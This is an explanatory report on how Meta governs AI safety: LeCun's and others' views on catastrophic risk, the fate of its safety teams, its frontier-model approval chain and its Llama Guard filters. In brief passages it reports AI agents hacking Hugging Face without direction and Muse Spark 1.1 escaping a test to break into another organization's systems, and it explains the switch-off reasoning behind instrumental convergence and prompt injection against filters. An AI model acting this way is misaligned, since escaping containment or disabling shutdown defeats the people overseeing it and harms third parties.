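# AI safety practice at Meta under leaders skeptical of AI risk

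## Who led AI at Meta and what they believed about its risks

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the few companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Mark Zuckerberg started the company in 2004 as a social network, and it opened an AI laboratory in 2013 to do research and improve its products, not out of concern about AI. Yann LeCun, its best-known AI scientist, spent years telling the public that an AI takeover was nothing to fear. Meta's approach to safety depended partly on who held authority over its models and what those people believed.

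Meta uses "catastrophic risk" to mean large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm that frontier AI makes possible. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. An AI risk skeptic doubts that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe or escape human control, but may still care a good deal about hate speech or lost jobs. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. When a company releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), run them and retrain them. In a closed release, people use the model through the company's products or interface without ever holding its weights, so the company can still change or withdraw it.

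At the other leading laboratories, people who feared an AI catastrophe held senior posts from the start. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg already regarded advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and the founders asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, with the stated aim that advanced AI should benefit humanity as a whole. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 to put safety research at the center of building large models. Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that many of Anthropic's founding staff sympathized with effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, although Amodei denies being an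 adherent. These founding motives do not guarantee that the laboratories will act carefully years later, when all three compete for customers.

### From FAIR to Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta, then called Facebook, founded Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in 2013 and hired Yann LeCun to run it. LeCun had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, when few researchers took them seriously, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun said he spent five years as FAIR's founding director and seven as chief AI scientist (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*).

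FAIR did open research, and other teams put AI into the products. In June 2022 the company dissolved the central organization that contained these teams. Meta (2022) explained that a central structure had made it hard to integrate AI deeply, and that product groups would now own their AI systems. FAIR, led by Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun, moved to Reality Labs Research, part of the virtual- and augmented-reality division. Jerome Pesenti, who had led the central organization for more than four years, left the company. The Responsible AI team moved to a social impact group, and Meta broke up the Responsible AI team in 2023.

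In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI. Ahmad Al-Dahle led it and reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. FAIR researchers had built the first Llama model, which Meta released the same month. The new group built the later versions, from Llama 2 in July 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025. The chain of authority over the models that outsiders downloaded therefore ran from Al-Dahle through Cox to Zuckerberg and did not include LeCun.

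Llama 4 went badly, and Meta later admitted that it had used specialized, unreleased versions of the model to raise its benchmark scores, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). In April 2025 Zuckerberg called Alexandr Wang, cofounder of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its leading principles were to rely on a few exceptional people and to be willing to start from scratch, as the two men recalled on a podcast described in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026). In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, made Wang its first chief AI officer and put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL).

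Wang took the post under heavy commercial pressure. He told the same podcast that at the end of 2025 Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took him aside many times to warn that a poor model would be "very, very bad in financial terms." He also did not control all of Meta's AI work. Kahn reported that in March 2026 the company created a separate unit for applied AI engineering under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth.

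The reorganization also meant that LeCun reported to Wang instead of Cox, as SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025) noted. On November 19, 2025, he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to a memo that Bloomberg obtained for *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, three months after he left. Unlike earlier Meta models, which had open weights, Muse Spark was a closed release. Muse Wonder, the division's first model that Meta itself calls frontier-class, followed in October 2026.

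### LeCun's case against an AI catastrophe

LeCun has made much the same argument for a decade. In a February 2016 Facebook post, which Muehlhauser reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016), LeCun wrote that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and in any case decades away. He wrote that it would take a series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. His argument covers motives, what current AI can do, and engineering.

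LeCun holds that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador explained why in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that natural selection gave even the simplest animals a survival instinct. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals gain social rank, so people tend to confuse intelligence with wanting power. AI systems, they wrote, did not evolve this way and pursue whatever goals people set for them. LeCun's favorite example is the orangutan, which is highly intelligent but lives mostly alone and has little use for dominance. He and Zador still named weapons, economic disruption and failures in life-critical systems as the risks that deserved attention.

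Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in a public exchange on Facebook that same month. He argued that a machine can be dangerous without any wish for power. Suppose a robot's only reward is 1 point for fetching coffee. A person nearby will switch it off before it finishes with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. As long as *p* is above zero, the best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the robot an instinct for survival. Researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them whatever its goal is. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. That is a fair point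 about the example, since if pressing the button carries an expected penalty *c*, the robot gains by pressing it only when *c* is smaller than *p*. But this protects people only as long as they can retaliate strongly enough to keep *c* from falling below *p*.

LeCun answered that nobody competent would build such a robot. Its designers would write safeguards into the objective, correct the objective when problems appeared and, if necessary, build a second machine to stop the first. He offered Facebook as an example of correction: it had stopped maximizing clicks, and later time spent in the app, once the side effects became clear. Russell thought the example proved the opposite, because Facebook's engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun is right that intelligence alone does not imply ambition, but his conclusion also depends on designers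 choosing good objectives, or at least noticing bad ones in time.

The second part of the argument concerns the limits of language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Llama and Muse. In a 2023 interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun called them an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines. He gave his reasons at greater length in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which works because the number of possible words is finite. The same method fails on video because nobody can compute a useful probability for every possible next frame. A language model on its own also lacks a "world model," which predicts how a proposed action would change the present state of the world. Without one, LeCun argues, it cannot plan properly. Finally, developers use examples from experts to correct a model's answers, but those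 examples cannot cover every possible question, and a system that seems brilliant can produce nonsense on an unusual one.

Events in November 2026 challenged this part of the case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Volunteers who maintain the proof-checking software Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof, as Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mowshowitz also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can reliably test, including improving AI itself. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) listed other AI results from the same ten days, but noted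 that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

LeCun had left some room for such results. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean journalist 박 in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). After the proof he joked that an AI that still cannot drive makes for an odd superintelligence, as Imperatrice reported in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (2026). The point about driving has some force, because he always expected language models to fall short in the physical world. But his exception is large, because AI research and breaking into computer systems both consist largely of mathematics and software. He also told Manyika that he had no doubt machines would one day match human intelligence in every domain,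 and his new company, AMI Labs, is working on the kind of system he thinks language models cannot become.

LeCun compares making AI safe with making aircraft safe. He told Fortune in June 2023 that asking today how to make advanced AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers made jets reliable through decades of testing and refinement, and he expects the same for AI. He proposes hard-wiring a set of objectives into the system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. He told TIME that designing these guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and less difficult than others think. He also told Fortune that if a system turns out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it."

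TIME's editors added a note to his comparison saying that the trial and error that made flying safe killed thousands of passengers. The analogy's main weakness is that engineers could learn from crashes because each crash was visible and the rest of the world survived it, whereas loss of control is by definition a failure that people cannot feasibly reverse. Bengio warned in the 2019 exchange that as systems grow more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

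Recent accidents can be read as supporting LeCun's view or as undermining it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. He said the agents had done what they were asked to do, and the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. If so, the failure was preventable, as he says. But it happened at one of the most experienced AI developers in the world, which counts against his argument, made since 2016, that competent builders do not leave out safeguards.

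### Who could decide

LeCun's fame makes it easy to overstate his part in Meta's safety decisions. He was a scientist and public voice who did not run the group that built and released Llama, though he defended its releases. When TIME asked about the danger of giving the technology away, he compared talk of lethal pathogens and cyberattacks to the plans of a James Bond villain. He did treat hate speech as a real harm. In the same interview, he called any hate speech that Facebook's systems missed a failure, and said the share taken down automatically had risen from about 25% to 95% in five years. He also conceded that working at Meta influenced his opinions to some extent.

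Zuckerberg had the final say. He controls a majority of Meta's votes through a special class of shares, so neither other shareholders nor the board could easily overrule him. Over the years he has remained optimistic about AI but become willing to name more of its dangers. In July 2017, during a live broadcast on Facebook, he called it irresponsible to drum up doomsday scenarios about AI. In July 2025, a month after hiring Wang, he wrote that superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. By August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he was still complaining that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom," but he listed keeping humanity in control of superintelligence among the problems to solve.

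Wang, who runs the division that builds the models, is even harder to call a skeptic. On November 22, 2026, in response to the Riemann proof, he wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving and that AI models would clearly be able to automate all of AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement," in which AI systems build ever better AI systems without limits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, described the alarm that followed across American politics. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called on elected officials to stop AI labs from handing control to machines.

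Wang replied that this path was not inevitable. He wrote that Meta had delayed the launch of Muse by months and that Zuckerberg had urged every laboratory to spend most of its computing power on serving customers rather than on AI that improves itself. He also wrote that Meta was putting more into safety every day and had "rigorous processes" for each step (quoted in Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026).

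## The safety teams and who approves a release

The processes Wang described in November 2026 are recent. Before then, the Meta staff whose job was to anticipate harm from AI worked on a social media company's products, in teams of at most a few dozen people.

Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set up a Responsible Innovation team in 2018. About two dozen engineers and ethics specialists consulted users, academics and outside privacy experts, then advised product teams on the harm a new feature might do. Meta disbanded the team in September 2022, after its revenue had fallen for the first time as a public company and its shares had lost more than half their value that year. Taylor (2022) reported in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that the company said it was still committed to the team's aims. Most members would get other roles, but Meta did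 not guarantee everyone a job.

The Responsible AI team dealt with the AI systems themselves. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* dates the team to 2019 and says its staff checked whether Meta trained its models on varied enough data. Facebook's AI had already caused harm when its automatic translation turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them," and police arrested him. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a summary of reporting by the news site Insider, says the team started in 2020 with 30 people and grew to nearly 40. The team published more than 20 "system cards," which explain how AI chooses what people see on Facebook and Instagram.

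The team therefore worked on fairness, bias, transparency and privacy. None of these accounts describes it testing whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The team that Meta later broke up did not study catastrophic risk, though some people alarmed by the breakup implied that it did.

### How Responsible AI lost its place

In the June 2022 reorganization, Responsible AI joined the Social Impact group, which was an odd fit. According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, Social Impact built tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platform, while the recommendation and advertising systems that Responsible AI was supposed to examine went to product engineering.

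Pesenti, the former head of the central AI organization, told Insider that the team's purpose also began to shift toward legal compliance that year under Esteban Arcaute, its technical lead. Pesenti thought the change was reasonable, but one insider described the new task as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again." By October 2023 the team had shrunk by about a third from its peak, to an estimated 25 people. According to IBTimes UK, Insider described what remained after the layoffs as "a shell of a team." Its members had little control over their work and had to negotiate at length before carrying out an initiative. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they could block a launch.

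Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most members moved to the generative AI group behind Llama and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). A Meta spokesperson said the company would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the change would help it "better scale to meet our future needs."

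### Inside the product team or outside it

Meta justified moving these people in its June 2022 announcement, writing that central teams reach their limits when the "last mile" is too far for the teams that have to use their work. Responsible AI's own history supports this. A separate team that must negotiate every initiative with the people who own the product will get little done. A specialist who sits with the engineers can question the training data before anyone has used it, when it is still easy to change. In March 2023 Meta said that most former Responsible Innovation staff were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Michael Bennett of Northeastern University, quoted by TechTarget, also thought the 2023 breakup might make managerial sense, either as a redistribution of staff or because the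 team brought in too little revenue.

The revenue explanation should worry outsiders most, because preventing harm rarely brings in money that anyone can count. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that their reviews and rewards depend on other things, including how quickly they launch. Krieger is not neutral, since he directed the kind of work that Meta cut back, but his point also applies to embedded safety staff. If the head of a product decides on a specialist's promotion, the specialist has a reason not to delay that product.

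A company can put advisers inside its product teams and still give separate reviewers the power to stop a launch. Meta had something close to this for ordinary product changes until 2025, when it began automating most of the reviews.

### Automated reviews and the cuts of 2025

Meta calls these checks privacy and integrity reviews. Integrity covers violent content, falsehoods and similar problems. Privacy reviews became compulsory after a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Under the old system, human assessors had to approve an update before its release. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

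In the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, an AI system immediately lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them, and the team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, such as those that raise new risks or on which the team wants more feedback.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions," that human experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta announced internally that decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with its European headquarters in Ireland.

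The 90% figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because it counts reviews and not the harm at stake. Most updates to an app are small, so software could clear nine out of ten while people examined every dangerous one, provided somebody sorted them correctly. The design is weak on this point, because the product team decides whether its own project needs a human reviewer. A team that fails to see a new risk will not ask for help with it, and an audit may catch the mistake only after launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments at Meta had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more favorable. She said a company cannot combine speed and quality without more AI, and that automation could cut duplicated work, but people still had to check the systems. The privacy advocates Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji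 (2025) rejected the change altogether in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* and called AI unsuited to the task.

In October 2025, Meta cut roughly 600 jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), according to AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). The cuts affected FAIR, product AI and AI infrastructure, the unit that had taken in part of the Responsible AI team two years earlier. TBD Lab, the new unit that held many of the expensive recent hires, was not cut. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) quoted Wang telling staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision." Some of those conversations could be ones in which staff raise objections. However, these reports do not describe the 600 as safety staff, and the cuts mainly show that Wang preferred a small group building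 models to a large research laboratory.

In the same week, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization, which had carried out the reviews Meta was now automating. The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025) cites a New York Times report that more than 100 people lost their jobs, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Michel Protti, the chief privacy and compliance officer for product, did not give a number. He wrote in his memo that a consistent, automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" than custom manual reviews. He also wrote that technology could now handle many routine decisions and free people for the hardest ones, according to Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*. A company spokesperson confirmed the cuts. Meta also merged several of the remaining compliance teams, including the data protection officer's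 office, into a single structure, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*.

Protti's claim about accuracy may be right for routine privacy rules, where a reviewer checks the same few conditions thousands of times, but he offered no figures for it in the memo as reported. Reliable compliance is also a narrower aim than preventing harm, because a feature can meet every listed requirement and still hurt people in a way the list doesn't cover.

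### The new safety staff

While Meta shrank these general review teams, MSL built its own safety staff, who worked on the models. Its preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team wrote the account of Muse Spark's risks with the division's AI security team. Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend. The contact for the account is Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) described as director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research." In June 2026 MSL also hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the security startup Virtue AI, and some of the startup's other staff to strengthen the security of AI agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

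These people study dangers that the Responsible AI team was not set up to study. Between 2022 and 2026, Meta spent less on human review of its ordinary products and more on testing its most capable models. The leader of the division that does this testing takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

### The approval chain of April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published alongside Muse Spark, gives authority over frontier models to Chief AI Officer Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The director carries out the risk assessments, produces the preparedness reports (Meta's published accounts of a model's tests, mitigations and release decision) and updates the framework.

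The work starts before the model is finished. Staff record what they expect the model to be able to do, how Meta plans to offer it and which existing models it will resemble. They also hold workshops on how such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and they design new tests for any route that the existing tests do not cover. A wider group from engineering, law, policy, privacy and other fields then takes part in the risk assessment. Meta described this step in almost the same words in version 1.1 of its earlier framework, and the new version adds security to the list of disciplines. Outside experts join where Meta considers it appropriate.

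Testers usually work on a version of the model without safety mitigations, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could have explained it, and a clever user might later get around the refusal.

The Chief AI Officer and the Director use these results to assign the model one of three risk levels: critical, high, or moderate or lower. The level determines which security measures and other protections Meta must put in place before it considers a release. Teams add the mitigations and check that they work. Meta then reviews the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the mitigations in place, usually by going through the catastrophe scenarios again and assessing how much the protected model would contribute to them. The research or product teams read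 the result, as do reviewers from other disciplines "as needed." Finally, an officer asks for more testing, requires more mitigations, or approves the release.

According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, testers could not rule out that the model, before mitigation, would substantially help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, so the two officers rated the risk high. Meta then added refusals and systems for detecting persistent misuse, and judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower. The officers consulted the Legal, Policy, Risk and Compliance teams throughout, and the review ended with sign-off on the risk ratings. The report's governance section identifies the Director only by title.

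Before the final assessment, Meta gave early versions of the model to a small percentage of people on its products, after switching on the chemical and biological protections. The framework permits this once a preliminary assessment is done. Early release is a sensible way to find faults that testers miss, but it means that the first people to use a new model depend on a lighter check than those who get it at the public launch.

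### How independent the approval is

Besides leading MSL, Wang runs TBD Lab, the unit inside it that develops the language models, according to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*. Under the framework, he oversees the whole testing and mitigation process and supervises the Director. The executive responsible for producing a competitive model therefore also helps decide how dangerous it is and whether to release it. A high risk rating means delay and extra work for his own division, which was already under commercial pressure.

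The framework gives the Director little power to check Wang, the Chief AI Officer. The deployment passage allows either of them to approve a model, but the accountability passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval before deployment. Read together, they let Wang release a model without the Director's agreement, but not the reverse. The two are supposed to assign the risk level jointly, but neither passage covers what happens if they disagree. Meta could have required both signatures, or had the Director report to somebody outside MSL. It did promise that the Chief AI Officer would give the Director enough staff, money and computing power to do the job well, though this leaves Wang in charge of the budget for checking his own models.

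There is a reasonable case for this design. Wang understands the models better than a board member or a lawyer would, and if one senior person is answerable for a release, nobody can shift the blame. The Muse Spark rating also supports the design, because the officers chose the high level when the evidence was unclear. However, the same officers then decided that the mitigations had reduced the risk enough, and the launch depended on that decision.

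Wang's beliefs may make the arrangement safer for now. Giella reported that, in posts in November 2026, Wang attacked the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable and said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Someone who believes this has a reason to use his power to delay a model. But the next Chief AI Officer would inherit the same authority and might share LeCun's views. If Meta had given the Director more independence, safety at Meta would depend less on who holds Wang's post.

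Employees outside Wang's chain of command provide some check. The framework refers to a "Lines of Defense" model, which is common in banks and other large companies. In its usual form, the people who run a business manage its risks, a separate risk and compliance staff checks them, and internal auditors check both. At Meta, an internal governance function periodically reviews how the company manages risk and oversees product teams' compliance. This checks the company's general practices more than any particular model. Meta also requires a risk review for every new launch across the company. If this is the review system Meta was automating in 2025, many launches may get only a questionnaire and an instant answer.

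The board of directors oversees what the framework calls "product and regulatory compliance." It has no stated role in rating or releasing a particular model. Given Zuckerberg's voting majority, anyone who wanted to overrule Wang would in practice have to persuade Zuckerberg.

### Reporting a problem

In April 2026, Meta had a general whistleblower policy and was still developing a protocol for reporting breaches of the new framework and serious dangers to the public from catastrophic risk. Employees will be able to report confidentially or anonymously, and Meta plans to update them on what it has done about their reports. It promises protection from retaliation for anyone who reports in good faith or refuses to break the law.

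Every report will ultimately reach Wang, the Director and the internal governance function. An engineer who believes Wang approved a model too early would therefore be complaining to Wang. Anonymity offers less protection in a small unit, where the details of a complaint may reveal who wrote it. The governance function would also see the report, so Wang could not quietly set it aside, but the obvious remedy is to keep a report away from the person it concerns.

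The framework's approval rules are mainly about deployment. They also leave open how Meta approves tests that could themselves cause harm, which became an urgent question in August 2026. During a test of its hacking ability, the model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and broke into another organization's systems. Two days after Meta disclosed the incident, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Zuckerberg to ask who at Meta may approve running a model with weakened refusals, by what criteria, and whether the teams involved had followed the company's internal review procedures (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She requested written answers by September 7.

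## Llama Guard and the other Purple Llama filters

Blunt Rochester asked about a model that Meta was running itself. When Meta releases open weights, other people run the model and decide what protections to add. Meta offers them Purple Llama, a collection of free safety software and tests that it launched on December 7, 2023.

When Meta launched Purple Llama in 2023, people had already downloaded Llama models more than 100 million times, according to the company's *Announcing Purple Llama*. A small company that builds a chatbot on one of these models rarely has its own red team or moderators, and Meta said it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers. The project is called purple because it combines the work of a red team, which attacks a system in computer security, and a blue team, which defends it. For the red-team work, Meta released CyberSecEval, which tests whether a model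 writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks. Llama Guard, the defensive tool, checks the messages going into and out of a chatbot. Meta allowed commercial use and advised developers to filter every input and output using rules suited to their product.

Within a day of the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) complained in *Announcing Purple Llama* that Meta's material mentioned prompt injection only once and misdescribed it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user. Getting a model to break its own rules is a different attack, called a jailbreak. Meta later built separate filters for the two attacks.

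### How Llama Guard judges a message

Llama Guard is a separate model that labels the messages to and from a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta built it from the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters, to keep running costs low (*Llama Guard*, 2023). They found the tools that websites already used to moderate comments unsuitable because those tools treated a user's question and a chatbot's answer as the same kind of text. Each tool also enforced one fixed policy through an online service, so developers couldn't rewrite the rules or retrain the filter.

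To use Llama Guard, a developer sends it a single block of text. The block contains an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of forbidden kinds of content, the conversation itself, and the required format for the answer, in that order. The first line of the answer must be "safe" or "unsafe." If it is "unsafe," a second line must give the codes of the categories that the message violates.

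In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard should answer "safe" when its task is to judge the user, and "unsafe," followed by the code for criminal planning, when its task is to judge the chatbot.

Llama Guard also provides a score. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it picks one. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses the threshold for blocking. A homework helper for children might block anything above 0.2, while a tool for crime novelists might block only scores above 0.8. To get a score for one hazard, a developer can list only that category.

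The 2023 list had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Developers could replace these with their own, and Inan and colleagues trained the model to judge messages only by the categories it was given. In some training examples they deleted categories that the message did not violate, and in others they deleted the category it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe."

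### Training and results in 2023

The team took its training prompts from a dataset Anthropic had published for harmlessness research. It kept the first message of each conversation and had an internal version of Llama write new answers, some helpful and some refusing. Meta's red team then labeled the prompts and answers, producing 13,997 pairs. Three quarters of the pairs, chosen at random, were used for training and the rest for testing.

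The categories varied widely in size. Criminal planning had 3,915 prompts, while suicide and self-harm had only 89, so the test quarter held about 22 self-harm prompts. With so few examples, a filter's score can be high or low by chance.

Inan and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the filter flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message raises recall but usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it summarizes the filter's performance in one number. A perfect filter scores 1, while random guessing scores about the share of unsafe messages in the test, roughly 0.48 for the prompts in Meta's own set.

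| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, user prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, chatbot answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Meta's own test sets favor Llama Guard, because the same people labeled the training and test data under the same rules. Perspective, a Google tool for spotting abusive comments, had no category for weapons. ToxicChat is the fairest comparison, because none of the three filters had trained on its roughly 10,000 samples from real conversations between people and AI. Llama Guard came first there by a small margin, but scored far lower than on Meta's data. On OpenAI's set it came a close second, and it moved ahead with a score of 0.872 when the prompt included two to four examples for each category.

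The team also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to do the same job. On Meta's test set, GPT-4 caught 95% of unsafe prompts with a precision of 72%, while Llama Guard caught 86% with a precision of 88%. A small specialized model could therefore compete with a much larger general one. These older results don't show how Llama Guard compares with current filters.

Inan and colleagues acknowledged Llama Guard's weaknesses. They had trained it only on English examples and did not guarantee that it would work in other languages. It could also misjudge anything that its training data did not cover. Because Llama Guard is itself a language model, an attacker might use prompt injection against it.

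### How often a flag is right

A filter's precision depends heavily on how rare harmful messages are. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages and 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. The filter catches 90% of the harmful messages, so it flags 90 and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless messages, which adds 198. Only 90 of the 288 flags are correct, so the filter's precision is 31%.

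If half of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the same filter would raise 4,600 flags, and 98% of them would be correct. Meta's 2023 test was much closer to this case than to ordinary traffic, since 48% of its prompts were unsafe. Given that share, Llama Guard's precision of 88% and recall of 86% imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless prompts. At the same rates, if 100 of the chatbot's 10,000 messages were harmful, Llama Guard would raise about 86 correct flags and 1,090 wrong ones, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. The true figure would probably be higher, because many harmless prompts in the test came from people trying to provoke a chatbot and were harder to judge than a request for a recipe.

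Developers can tolerate many wrong flags if each one only triggers a second check by a slower model or a person. But if every flag blocks a message, most of the people the filter stops have done nothing wrong, and their complaints give developers a good reason to raise the threshold or switch the filter off.

### From six categories to fourteen

Meta kept extending Llama Guard over the next year and a half. By May 2024 it had added Llama Guard 2 to the project. Llama Guard 3 came in text versions with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* lists eight languages for Llama Guard 3: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. The smallest version suits phones and other devices with little computing power.

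A third variant, with 11 billion parameters, could judge a prompt that contained an image. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, the license for this filter and the image models it was supposed to protect gave no rights to people living in the European Union or companies based there, although Europeans could still use products that contained them.

The latest version is Llama Guard 4, which Meta released on April 29, 2025. It has 12 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics processor and replaces both the 8-billion-parameter text model and the image model. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* adds that it can handle several images in one prompt, which the earlier image model could not. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says that the filter cannot judge an image without accompanying text, and that this text should be in English. Meta also does not support its use on images made with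 generative AI, which is a serious gap because users can easily make such images and upload them to a chatbot.

The categories changed more than the size. Llama Guard 3 and 4 follow a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, and the text versions add a fourteenth for attempts to abuse the tools a model uses to run code. The newer list includes defamation, privacy, intellectual property and false information about how to vote, and it gives child exploitation its own category.

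Another new category covers specialized financial, medical or legal advice. A company that builds a medical assistant would have to remove or rewrite this category, or the filter would flag many of the answers the product is meant to give. The self-harm rule became looser. In 2023 Inan and colleagues treated even a kind reply to a suicidal user as unsafe unless it linked to health resources. The newer description forbids only content that enables, encourages or excuses self-harm.

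In 2023, biological and chemical weapons shared a category with guns. They are now listed under "indiscriminate weapons," with nuclear and radiological ones. LeCun made light of this danger, but Meta's filter has covered biological weapons since its first version, so the list was not based simply on his view of which risks mattered. Nothing on the list deals with loss of control. The closest entry is in the code category, which includes attempts to break out of the isolated environment in which a model runs code.

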